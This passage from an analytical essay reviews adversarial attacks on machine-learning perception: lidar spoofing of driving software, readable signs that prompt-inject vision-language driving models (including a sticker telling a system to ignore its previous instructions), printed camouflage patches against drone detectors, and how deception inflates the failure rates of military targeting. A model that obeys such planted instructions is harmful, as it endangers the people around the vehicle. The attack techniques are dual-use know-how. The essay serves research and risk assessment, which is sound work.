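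The researchers designed a second attack for newer lidars that can recognise their own pulses. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. At that closer range, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the laser may have added little there.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a development vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but with the laser on, it hit the car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These tests followed the attack through to a collision or a stop, but the vehicle was much simpler than a robotaxi. It relied on a single lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and its software grouped nearby points into objects instead of using a trained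 detector.

The broadest results for trained detectors come from simulation. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added phantom cars to recordings from Waymo's vehicles, removed the lidar points of real cars, and tested nine detectors. The table compares the detectors with the lowest and highest accuracy on ordinary recordings. It includes only the most detailed stationary phantoms and the removals over the widest angle.

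| Detector | Accuracy score on ordinary recordings | Phantom cars accepted | Real cars hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The more accurate detector was better at finding a car from the few points the attack had left, but it was also more likely to accept a phantom. Zhang and colleagues think the cause may be a common training method in which developers paste recorded cars into other scenes. This improves accuracy on ordinary recordings, but it may also train the detector to accept inserted cars.

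The one detector that combined camera images with lidar still reported 37% of the same phantoms as real objects. The figures for hidden cars are probably somewhat high, because Zhang and colleagues counted a car as hidden whenever no detection box closely matched its true position, even if the detector had reported a car slightly to one side.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams so that it misses real objects or detects ones that aren't there. The researchers confirmed the effect in controlled outdoor experiments and used Autoware and a driving simulator to study how a car would react. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targeted the software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar data. In experiments with ground vehicles, a laser shifted the computed position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. A car with that error could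 leave the road even if it had correctly detected every object around it.

### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which can read text in a picture, so an attacker can target them with a sign in plain words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked DriveLM, a research system that asks such a model about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. In their scenes, a car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the attacker wants it to drive on.

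This was also a black-box attack. A sign reading "Proceed" failed in one set of colours but worked in another, so the researchers used software to search for effective combinations of wording and colour.

They then tested the signs on pictures they had not used in the search. When DriveLM used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, it chose the attacker's action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% of the time without one. With InternVL, a model whose weights anyone can download, the figures were 51% and 33%. The 51% alone overstates the signs' effect, because DriveLM with InternVL often made the same error without a sign.

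Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, later models that read even better could be easier to mislead in this way, unless developers also train them to distrust such signs. The researchers reported success rates above 87% in tests with printed signs and a small robotic vehicle.

Two more recent papers extend these attacks. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulated environments, on tasks not specific to driving. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign that tells a driving system to ignore its previous instructions and turn right. None of these results comes from a production car.

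### From a fooled model to a crash

A detector's error causes a collision only if several other things also go wrong. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, sets out the conditions for each attack. Using a laser to hide an object, for instance, works only if the car's software relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data, and if the attacker can keep up the attack with few interruptions. The vehicle that hit the inflatable car met the first condition because it had no other sensor to check the lidar against.

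Reducing every laboratory success rate by the same proportion wouldn't correct for these extra steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the published 52% success rate fell to an average of 7%, but the attack with a published rate of 19% produced a sticker that fooled one car every time. McAfee also found a production camera easier to fool than its own laboratory classifier. A successful attack on an isolated model is a good reason to test the complete vehicle for the same weakness, but the laboratory success rate doesn't provide even an upper limit on how often that vehicle will fail.

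None of these experiments is linked to a real crash caused by a physical attack. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research, and McAfee called its own work "highly academic". Manufacturers might not hear of every case, since crash forms have no field for altered signs and an attacker can peel off a sticker afterwards.

The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that cars can resist these attacks, because few people on the road have a reason to try them. The second car in Wang and colleagues' tests displayed the unaltered stop sign on every run and failed on every run with either of two stickers. If nobody used those stickers on a public road, the car's crash record would not show this weakness.

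## Can printed patterns hide vehicles from overhead detectors?

A pattern on a truck's roof has to fool a drone tens or hundreds of metres up, where the pattern fills far fewer pixels than the stickers that fooled production cars at street distances. Researchers can hide cars and aircraft from overhead detectors quite reliably by digitally pasting a pattern into a photograph. The few teams that have printed their patterns and filmed them from above got results ranging from a steep fall in the detector's confidence to no effect.

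### Patches on a screen

Camouflage nets are impractical for large aircraft, which take a long time to cover and may still show a recognisable outline. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) proposed covering a small part of the plane with an adversarial patch instead. Most of the researchers worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and two worked at the Dutch defence ministry. They attacked YOLOv2, an early model in a popular family of fast detectors, with full knowledge of the model. They computed the patches on satellite and Google Earth images and tested them on other images from the same collection.

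The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises when a detector finds more real objects and falls when it reports false ones. They treated the detector's own output on unaltered images as correct, so its starting score was 100%. As a control, they used patches of random noise.

| Patch | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
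| Large, on the plane | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the plane, and the small patch was a tenth. The small patch is better evidence that the computed pattern itself matters, because random noise of that size barely affected the detector. Two even smaller patches worked no better than one, and a less colourful version was much weaker. When the researchers shrank the large patch to the small size, it beat random noise by only 23.6 points, while the patch they had computed at that size beat it by about 56.

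Adhikari and colleagues did not print any patches, but they expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because earlier printed patches had hidden people from cameras at ground level.

### Two outdoor tests

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed two patch designs. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car. The researchers filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3, and computed the patches using photographs of the same two places taken from the same heights.

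In the side street, the roof patches lowered the detector's average confidence that a car was present by 66% to 80%. The ground strips lowered it by 57% for one car and 25% for another. In the car park, the roof patches lowered it by 79%, 49% and 25% for three different cars. (The text of the paper gives a maximum of 85%, but the largest fall in its table is 80%.)

A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the car. If a car scored 0.9 without a patch and the detection threshold were 0.5, the detector would still find it after a 25% fall in confidence, to about 0.68, but would miss it after an 80% fall, to 0.18.

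The outdoor tests also did not include printed random patterns as a control. On a screen, random patterns on the cars' roofs lowered the detector's confidence by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. The outdoor falls of 49% and 25% in the car park were no larger than the 51% from random patterns, so covering part of the roof might explain them. The side-street results are better evidence that the computed pattern still worked once printed.

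In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested patches outdoors and could not find a single video frame in which one worked as intended. Most of the researchers worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed a patch four feet square to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, each trained on different images, on every patch, so the tests included both white-box and black-box attacks.

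The patches had disrupted the detector in digital tests. One patch cut the average precision of the version trained on low-altitude drone images from 71% to 14%, while a random patch of the same size left it at 71%. But the patch mostly caused false detections and hid few vehicles. Average recall, which reflects how many of the real vehicles the detector found, fell only from 77% to 74%.

Hartnett and colleagues checked the patches for printing mistakes. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector again reported objects that weren't there. A patch pasted digitally into the desert images also worked. They suspect the patches failed outdoors mainly because of scale. On a screen, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its intended size canceled its effect.

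The scale changed far more outdoors. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel in the satellite images it was placed on covers 30 centimetres of ground. The patch therefore covered a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, about a fortieth of that width, so the digital result is weak evidence of how well a patch small enough to fit on a Jeep would work.

Du and colleagues gave their patches much better conditions than Hartnett and colleagues did. They filmed from half the height or less, matched the size of the patch on the screen to its printed size, and varied its scale, angle and brightness while computing it. Hartnett's team varied the scale for only one patch, which did no better. Hartnett's team also looked for missed or false detections, so a patch that only lowered the detector's confidence would have counted as a failure.

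Hartnett and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples don't pose an immediate threat to overhead detection, but they acknowledged that better models and other attacks could change the result. Their detectors were weak. The one trained on satellite images had an average precision of 5%, compared with 28% for the winner of a public competition on the same kind of images. The study shows that a patch can work on a screen and fail completely outdoors, but it can't establish how often that happens.

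### A repeated measurement

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) appears to add a third outdoor test. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model, and their on-screen results are new. A computed patch on the roof cut average precision from 56.22% to 5.98%. A random patch cut it to 20.01%, so applying any patch at all accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost.

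Du and colleagues had already published the outdoor measurements that Woo and Lee report. Woo and Lee describe the printing and filming as part of their own study, but they cite Du and colleagues in the caption of their results table. All 11 confidence ratios match the earlier ones to three decimal places, and the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames are also the same. The measurements should therefore count once, as Du and colleagues' work.

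Du and colleagues had also already reported that the best placement on a screen was not the best outdoors. On a screen, the ground strips lowered the detector's confidence more than the roof patch did, but outdoors the roof patch lowered it more. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on how they line up with the car, and that a small change in viewpoint or position can spoil the alignment, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

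Even on a screen, whether the strips or the roof patch works better depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's tests, the strips lowered confidence by 86% and the roof patch by 73%, but the roof patch left the detector with lower average precision. Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patches does not help. That is mostly true for confidence, but in all six comparisons of average precision, the patches computed with simulated weather lowered it more.

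Other researchers are more optimistic about patterns on the ground. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed patterns around the target without covering it. They report strong results in real scenes and good transfer between overhead detectors. The related *CBA* (2023) argues that earlier attacks were too weak and required covering the target. Ground patterns might suit aircraft parked on an airfield, but a truck would lose the pattern's protection when it drove away.

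### The limits of distance and ink

A camera pixel records the average colour of the area it covers, so a distant camera can't capture fine detail in a patch. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as the number of pattern elements that fall within one image pixel:

*ρ* = *Rg*/*s*

*R* is the number of elements across the patch, *s* is the patch's width in metres and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a patch 256 elements and 2.0 metres wide, in an image with 0.056 metres per pixel, the formula gives

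*ρ* = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.17

Each pixel therefore blends a block of about seven by seven elements into a single colour, and the patch is only about 36 pixels wide. If the drone doubles its height, the patch shrinks to 18 pixels. Printing at higher resolution doesn't help, so an attacker has to use a larger patch or coarse shapes that survive the blending.

The printed patch may have failed in the desert because it covered too few pixels in the camera's image. If Hartnett and colleagues' camera had the same field of view as the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, the patch would have been about 11 pixels wide from 400 feet, compared with at least 160 pixels on the screen.

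Shrestha and colleagues tested their patches on simulated aerial images of a city. They attacked both detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They had full knowledge of one segmentation model, and against it the patch's success fell steeply with camera height when the camera pointed almost straight down.

| Simulated height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
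| 19 to 30 metres | 69% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 4% |

Each rate comes from only 55 to 68 views of vehicles, but the trend is clear. The patch also worked better when seen from nearly overhead. Across all heights, it succeeded in 29% of views within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees, where a flat roof looks like a thin strip.

The four detectors were harder to fool. The patches succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases, while an ordinary-looking decal of the same size succeeded in 1% to 5%. Computed patterns outperformed the decal by at most 2.6 percentage points.

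The limited colour range of printer ink affects attacks less predictably. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than those requested. They then computed patches using only colours the printer could reproduce. These worked better than patches with idealised colours against three of six ordinary segmentation models, but worse against two of the four detectors. Further tests ruled out duller colours and a smaller choice of colours as explanations, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

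Smoothness has a similar trade-off. Woo and Lee varied the penalty on fine detail when they computed the ground strips. With no penalty, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 33%. A moderate penalty increased the drop to about 80%, but a very strong one reduced the drop to 47% because it smoothed the pattern into nearly uniform colour.

### One pattern for every vehicle

An army would want to print one pattern for many trucks, and the pattern would have to work from any direction a drone approached. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much effectiveness a patch loses by meeting these requirements. On 24 simulated overhead images of pickup trucks, they compared a printable patch for general use with patches computed separately for each image.

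The patch for general use hid the vehicle from the segmentation model in 42% of the images, and the tailored patches hid it in all of them. Outside the area they covered, the tailored patches made the model miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels, compared with 3% for the general patch. Without the printing limits, these figures rose to 47% and 6.5%.

The researchers tested each of these tailored patches on the same image it was made for, so the results are an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker in the field can't know the exact image in advance. Published pictures in which a small patch makes an entire vehicle disappear may come from this easier task, so they are a poor guide to how well painted patterns would hide a fleet.

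### Twenty-one failures in a row

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a patch and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, from distances equivalent to drone heights of about 12 to 49 metres. Of these pairs, 21 fell within the range they had simulated, and in all 21 the detector found the vehicle both with and without the patch.

This doesn't prove that the patch never works. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

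*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

A patch that worked 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in one experiment out of 20, so the result can't rule out the 12.1% success rate the researchers found in simulation. They estimate that a proper test would need about 100 pairs.

The 13.3% limit also depends on the 21 pairs being independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven independent trials, for which the same calculation gives an upper limit of 35%.

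The patch succeeded once, lowering the detector's score from 0.570 to 0.356, in a photograph that the researchers excluded because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. This result fits the simulated finding that patches work better at close range, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the patch would work.

The choice of model also makes the test less informative. The researchers used the detector RetinaNet. In simulation, the patch had hardly outperformed the plain decal against it, so there was little effect that printing could have weakened. They had also hoped to test a segmentation model, but it outlined the toy vehicles too poorly even without a patch. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

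| Study | Detector | Attacker's knowledge | Height | Control | Result with printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Full | Satellite and aerial images | Random noise | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Full | 40 and 60 m | Random pattern, on screen only | Confidence fell by 25% to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, four versions | Full, and transfer between versions | Mostly 120 m | Random pattern, on screen only | No success in any frame |
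| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3 | Full | About 40 m | Random pattern | No new measurements |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet in the printed test | Full | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | Plain decal, in simulation only | 0 of 21 |

None of these teams compared a printed patch with a camouflage net or a tarpaulin outdoors. Hartnett and colleagues argue that such an attack is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as simple camouflage and decoys. That standard is harder to meet for a truck that can park under trees than for a large aircraft on open tarmac.

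### Patterns that are meant to fool people too

A brightly coloured patch might hide a plane from software but draw the attention of anyone viewing the image. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, criticised the earlier Dutch patches as too conspicuous and too large to fit on an aircraft. Their method alternated between making the patch more deceptive and bringing its colours closer to those of the image beneath.

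Wise and Plested tested a less visible patch on five photographs of aircraft, on a screen and with full knowledge of the detector. Plain white and black patches lowered the detector's average precision to about 69%. A conspicuous computed patch lowered it to 7.3%, and the less visible one to 6.7%. By a standard measure of colour difference, the less visible patch was 34% closer to the original image. Wise and Plested computed a separate patch for each photograph, which is easier than computing one patch for all of them, and they did not ask anyone to look for the patches.

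*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a method for designing clothing patterns that starts with a fixed set of camouflage colours and computes only the shapes. The software scatters 256 points over the pattern, gives each a colour, and colours every pixel to match its nearest point. Moving the points changes the shapes, and the result resembles the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have used.

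On simulated clothing, these patterns cut a detector's average precision for people to 26–29%, compared with 59–70% for patterns with the same colours but randomly placed points. The drop is therefore due to the shapes and not just the clothing. But the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes and switched to another set of colours. Smaller changes to a single colour weakened the effect less, but fading or mud could still be a problem for a real uniform.

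The Fraunhofer paper concludes that people can't tell the computed patterns from random ones, but it reports no test with human observers. A soldier who struggles to tell two camouflage patterns apart could still easily spot a person wearing one. The researchers did not print the patterns and explicitly do not claim that they would conceal anyone in practice.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film a volunteer wearing them outdoors. They report that the clothing remained effective as the wearer moved and the distance changed. However, they counted every frame in which the detector missed the wearer as a success and describe no comparison with ordinary clothes. Some of those misses might have happened without the printed clothing.

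Yan and colleagues also wanted the clothing to deceive people. Their evidence is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when the software tried to match natural and military colours. That score justifies testing the clothes on human observers but can't replace such a test. The simulated camera was angled only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal, so the results are also weak evidence of how the clothing would perform against a drone directly overhead. Neither of the 2026 studies covers vehicles, which have larger flat surfaces but can also give off a lot of heat.

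### Conditions on a battlefield

A printed pattern that works in daylight video could be almost invisible to a drone's thermal camera, because ink changes the light a surface reflects but has much less effect on the heat it gives off. The Fraunhofer paper cites earlier research in which people evaded infrared detectors by wearing patterns made of aerogel, an insulating material. Hiding a truck from both kinds of camera would require one pattern in colour and another in heat on the same surface.

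A drone also films continuously, while the vehicle tests scored each frame separately. Tracking software could keep following a vehicle it had already detected through frames in which the patch hides it. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the patch hid few vehicles from above 50 metres and most from below 30, so a drone descending towards a truck would probably detect it before the pattern became effective. The pattern might still cause a late miss if the weapon had to detect the truck again during its final approach.

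In the system that Adhikari and colleagues describe, an operator reviews only what the software flags, so even a garish patch could hide a plane from both the software and the operator. If someone also watches the live video, the same patch could draw their attention to the plane.

An attacker also has to know which model to fool. All the vehicle experiments used publicly available detectors, and most gave the attacker full knowledge of them. Du and colleagues consider such knowledge realistic if the enemy's detector is adapted from an open-source model, or if the attacker can obtain the detector and reverse-engineer it.

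Readable code in a captured drone, like the code from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage that Katola reported in August 2026, might reveal the type of model, the image size and the detection threshold. To compute a patch directly, an attacker would also need the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry the weights on board, so an army that recovered the memory intact might obtain them too.

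Drones of the same type probably run the same software, so capturing one could expose many. But the next update could make that knowledge out of date, and the pattern would then have to transfer to the new model. On-screen results suggest that transfer is unpredictable. Yan and colleagues' clothing pattern for YOLOv8 hid the wearer from that model in 67% of cases, but from YOLOv9 in only 14%. The patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* transferred much better and clearly lowered average precision on models from four generations of YOLO.

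Capturing the enemy's model wouldn't solve the problem of distance either. Hartnett and colleagues knew everything about their four detectors, and their patches still failed in the desert. An army with the enemy's software could compute a pattern for the right model, but it would still need to test the pattern by flying a similar drone over a painted truck.

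## Do crash rates understate how often targeting systems will fail?

Rare scenes like the white trailer in Florida add little to a car's crash rate, even if its detector fails in nearly all of them. But an enemy that finds a way to hide one truck from a detector can use the same method on all its trucks, and so make such scenes common.

This is the core of the argument that crash rates understate how often machine-learning weapons will fail. Much of what Cummings infers from cars is unaffected by it, because she uses crashes to predict the ways weapons will fail and doesn't estimate how often. The argument applies to anyone who treats a low crash rate as a reason to trust a similar detector in a weapon.

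### The case for understatement

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, compares weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Unlike a power plant, a weapon has an enemy who gains when it goes wrong. Scharre says this adds dangers such as false data and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour. A possible example is the stock market crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones lost nearly 10% within minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with using fast trading algorithms to manipulate the market, although independent researchers think several causes combined.

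Scharre also warns that many weapons of the same type could fail at once if they share a fault. Robotaxis in a fleet share faults too, as Waymo's recall over school buses showed, but the scenes that trigger those faults occur by chance, spread over months and cities. An enemy could present the same scene to a hundred drones in one night. If the drones attack without supervision, nobody may notice the trick until it has worked on all of them.

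In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group EFF, Eckersley (2018) argued that armed forces should not use machine learning where an enemy can influence the input, until researchers understand attacks on it better and can defend against them. That rules out most targeting and leaves work such as logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity.

Eckersley used a printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle as the main example, and called such attacks very easy for anyone who can inspect the model. Outdoor tests have since cast doubt on this for patterns viewed from a drone, because Hartnett and colleagues knew everything about their detectors and their attacks still failed. But Eckersley's advice doesn't depend on computed patterns, because a net or a dummy tank is also an input that the enemy controls.

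The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, expects computed attacks in war, where the enemy has the time and motive to construct them, though he accepts that they might be rare in everyday life because they take so much effort. Armies most want to send machines where their own soldiers would be in the greatest danger, which is often where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

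### A formula for the failure rate

Let *q* be the share of inputs that someone has arranged to deceive the system. Let *b* be the system's failure rate on benign inputs, both ordinary and unusual, and *a* its failure rate on deceptive ones. The overall failure rate is

*F* = (1 − *q*)*b* + *qa*

A hypothetical detector fails on 1% of benign inputs and 40% of deceptive ones, and is used in a war where 20% of inputs are deceptive. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%, but someone who had tested it only on benign inputs would expect 1%. If the developers retrain the detector and cut its failure rate on deceptive inputs to 5%, the overall rate falls to 1.8%. If they instead halve its failure rate on benign inputs, the overall rate only falls to 8.4%, because deceptive inputs account for about nine-tenths of the failures.

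Subtracting *b* from both sides gives the amount by which the benign rate understates the total:

*F* − *b* = *q*(*a* − *b*)

The understatement disappears if the enemy never uses deception, or if the detector fails no more often on deceptive inputs than on benign ones. It also matters less if the detector already fails often on benign inputs. If *b* were 40%, *a* 60% and *q* still 20%, the total would be 44%, a tenth higher than the benign rate.

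The 8.8% is an average, and deception is likely to come in clusters, so a commander who plans for 8.8% will expect too few misses in some columns of trucks and too many in others. If all ten trucks in a column carry paint that works 40% of the time, the detector will miss four on average. If none of the trucks carries the paint, there is only about a 10% chance that it will miss any.

The three quantities also affect one another. An enemy will use a trick more often if it works, and drop or replace it once the other side has retrained its detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new trick works 40% of the time for a month, until retraining cuts this to 5%. With one new trick a year, *a* averages 7.9% and the overall failure rate is 2.4%. With a new trick every three months, *a* averages 16.7% and the overall rate is 4.1%. With a new trick every month, the overall rate stays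 at 8.8% no matter how diligently the developers retrain.

Retraining may achieve less in practice than in these examples. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6% on uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8% on 303 real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and special camouflage covers. The researchers then used image-editing software to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9% and closed 44% of the gap.

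Even adding plain black bars to the training pictures raised the score to 62.6%, so part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The best version was trained without photographs of real camouflage, so developers could prepare for nets and branches before an enemy used them. It also did no worse on uncamouflaged vehicles.

These scores can't go directly into the formula because average precision is not a failure rate. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. A drone's detector might have more trouble finding the vehicle at all.

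### Counting decoys

Decoys cause false detections, and the number of these depends on how many decoys the enemy puts out as well as on the detector. In another invented example, a battlefield contains 50 real targets and 50 decoys. The targeting system accepts 90% of the real targets and 70% of the decoys as real, and attacks everything it accepts. It therefore attacks 45 real targets and 35 decoys, so 44% of its 80 attacks are wasted.

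In this battle, the system missed 10% of the real targets, misjudged 40% of the 100 objects, and wasted 44% of its attacks. The formula gives the same 40% with *b* = 10%, *a* = 70% and *q* = 50%. A trial on a test range without decoys would have found the same 10% of missed targets but no wasted attacks.

If the enemy put out 150 decoys instead of 50, the system would attack 105 of them, and 70% of its attacks would be wasted, even though the detector was no worse than before. Tests of the detector alone could not predict that percentage, because it depends on how many decoys the enemy can afford.

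### Crashes per mile and errors per engagement

A crash rate measures something different from *b*, although the argument so far has used it in place of *b*. If a car averages 30 mph and its detector processes ten images a second, the detector will process 1.2 billion images over a million miles. If the car crashes once in that distance, the detector could have made an error in a thousand of those images or in a hundred million.

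A crash rate could be higher or lower than the rate of serious perception errors, because most detector errors don't cause a crash and many crashes have other causes. A drone in its final dive has fewer chances than a car to recover from a detector error, so the same detector could cause more failures in a drone even if nobody tried to deceive it.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Scharre describes how a combination of human and technical failures led American Patriot air-defence batteries to shoot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The last two rates in the table are calculated from figures in his account.

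| Two friendly aircraft shot down, out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 Patriot engagements | 18% |
| 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft | 0.005% |
| Millions of possible encounters between a Patriot battery and a friendly aircraft | 0.0002% or less |

Army investigators called the 18% unacceptable. The figure comes from only 11 engagements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 52%, so it is a poor forecast of the rate in the next war. The rate per flight is more useful to a pilot who wants to know the risk of taking off.

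A crash rate per mile is most like a weapon's error rate per flight, because it mostly counts driving in which nothing went wrong. Comparing it with a weapon's error rate per engagement would make the weapon look far worse, even if the car and the weapon had equally good detectors. Part of any gap between cars and weapons could therefore come from the different denominators rather than from deception.

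### Limits on where a weapon operates

Armed forces can also choose where to use a weapon, much as robotaxi companies choose their cities. Scharre thought in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably already attack military vehicles lawfully in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if their users tightly limited when and where they operated.

Such limits work mainly by lowering *b*. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes the American military's best-known AI project, which began by finding objects in drone video. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. This drop happened without any enemy deception, and an army that used the models only in deserts would have avoided most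 of it.

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate do less to lower *q*. They could help if the weapon operated only for a few minutes after scouts had checked the area, because the enemy would have little time to set up decoys. But as Danks observes, armies want these weapons for places the enemy controls. An enemy that works out the limits can also move its forces to places where the weapon isn't allowed to operate.

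### The cost of a disguise

Deception requires money and labour and sometimes reduces speed, which limits how often an enemy will use it. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, estimated how much speed uncrewed boats packed with explosives lose through deception. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage for such attacks in the Red Sea, and some of the attacking boats carried dummies in place of a crew.

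Reifschneider first tested computed patches for the hull by pasting them digitally into pictures. The patches hid the boat from the camera's detector in 5% to 29% of attempts, depending on the detector and how much the attacker knew about it. In 420 attempts, no patch made the detector label the boat as harmless. A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, so the port's defenders would notice the mismatch.

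A boat that really looks like a pleasure craft is harder to flag. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, and there is no mismatch between the camera and radar because both detect a boat. Reifschneider therefore added a check for boats approaching faster than harmless boats of their kind usually do. In simulated direct attacks that began within four nautical miles, the check flagged 94% to 95% of the boats posing as pleasure craft at 15 to 20 knots.

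The disguise still works, but to avoid the check the boat has to close in at less than 10.9 knots. From six nautical miles, that would take at least 31 minutes, compared with 11 minutes at about 30 knots. An attacker could also approach at an angle and turn towards the port for the last mile, which would leave the defenders about half a minute's warning. All of these attacks were simulated, using recorded ship positions in place of radar.

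In the formula, a second sensor lowers *a*, and the lost speed may lower *q* by making the disguise less attractive. But a simple trick like painting a truck doesn't slow it down, so an army could stripe its whole fleet even if the stripes seldom worked.

### Would people do any better?

People also make mistakes under deception, so AI targeting systems should be compared with human operators facing the same tricks. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers and reported destroying about 80 of them, according to PBS. Most of the objects they hit, and possibly all, now appear to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* puts the number of reported strikes at 100 and reaches the same conclusion.

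If that is right, the crews wasted nearly all of these attacks, compared with 44% in the invented decoy example. But the record doesn't separate decoys from tanker trucks that happened to look like launchers, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to deception.

Direct comparisons between people and software are rare. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a command exercise in which the team playing the enemy attempted nine feints, or sham attacks. The software identified four and the human staff three, a difference too small to show that either was better. The software also analysed troop movements rather than pictures.

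*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts a case from Manson's book in which a Maven algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes during an American raid, after everyone watching the video had missed them. Yet more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. A detector that flags a great deal will sometimes find things that people miss, but it will also produce many false detections.

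Whether people do better probably depends on the trick. Danks argues that computed patterns hardly affect people, since nobody would mistake the turtle for a rifle. People have no such obvious advantage against decoys and disguises. Reifschneider notes that a disguised boat can fool a lookout as well as a camera, and cites a simulation in which two-thirds of operators watching security cameras missed a conspicuous event.

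The formula can also compare software with people. Using subscripts *s* for software and *p* for people, the difference between their failure rates is

*Fₛ* − *Fₚ* = (1 − *q*)(*bₛ* − *bₚ*) + *q*(*aₛ* − *aₚ*)

In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report. If we treat these results as performance without deception, the software fails about 40% of the time and people 16%, a gap of 24 percentage points. If 20% of inputs were deceptive, the software could match people overall only if its failure rate on those inputs were 96 points lower than theirs. If half of the inputs were deceptive, its failure rate on them would need to be 24 points lower.

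Newer software may have narrowed or closed that gap. The comparison also leaves out speed, a large part of Maven's appeal. An analyst who gets 84% right may have time to review only a fraction of the pictures.

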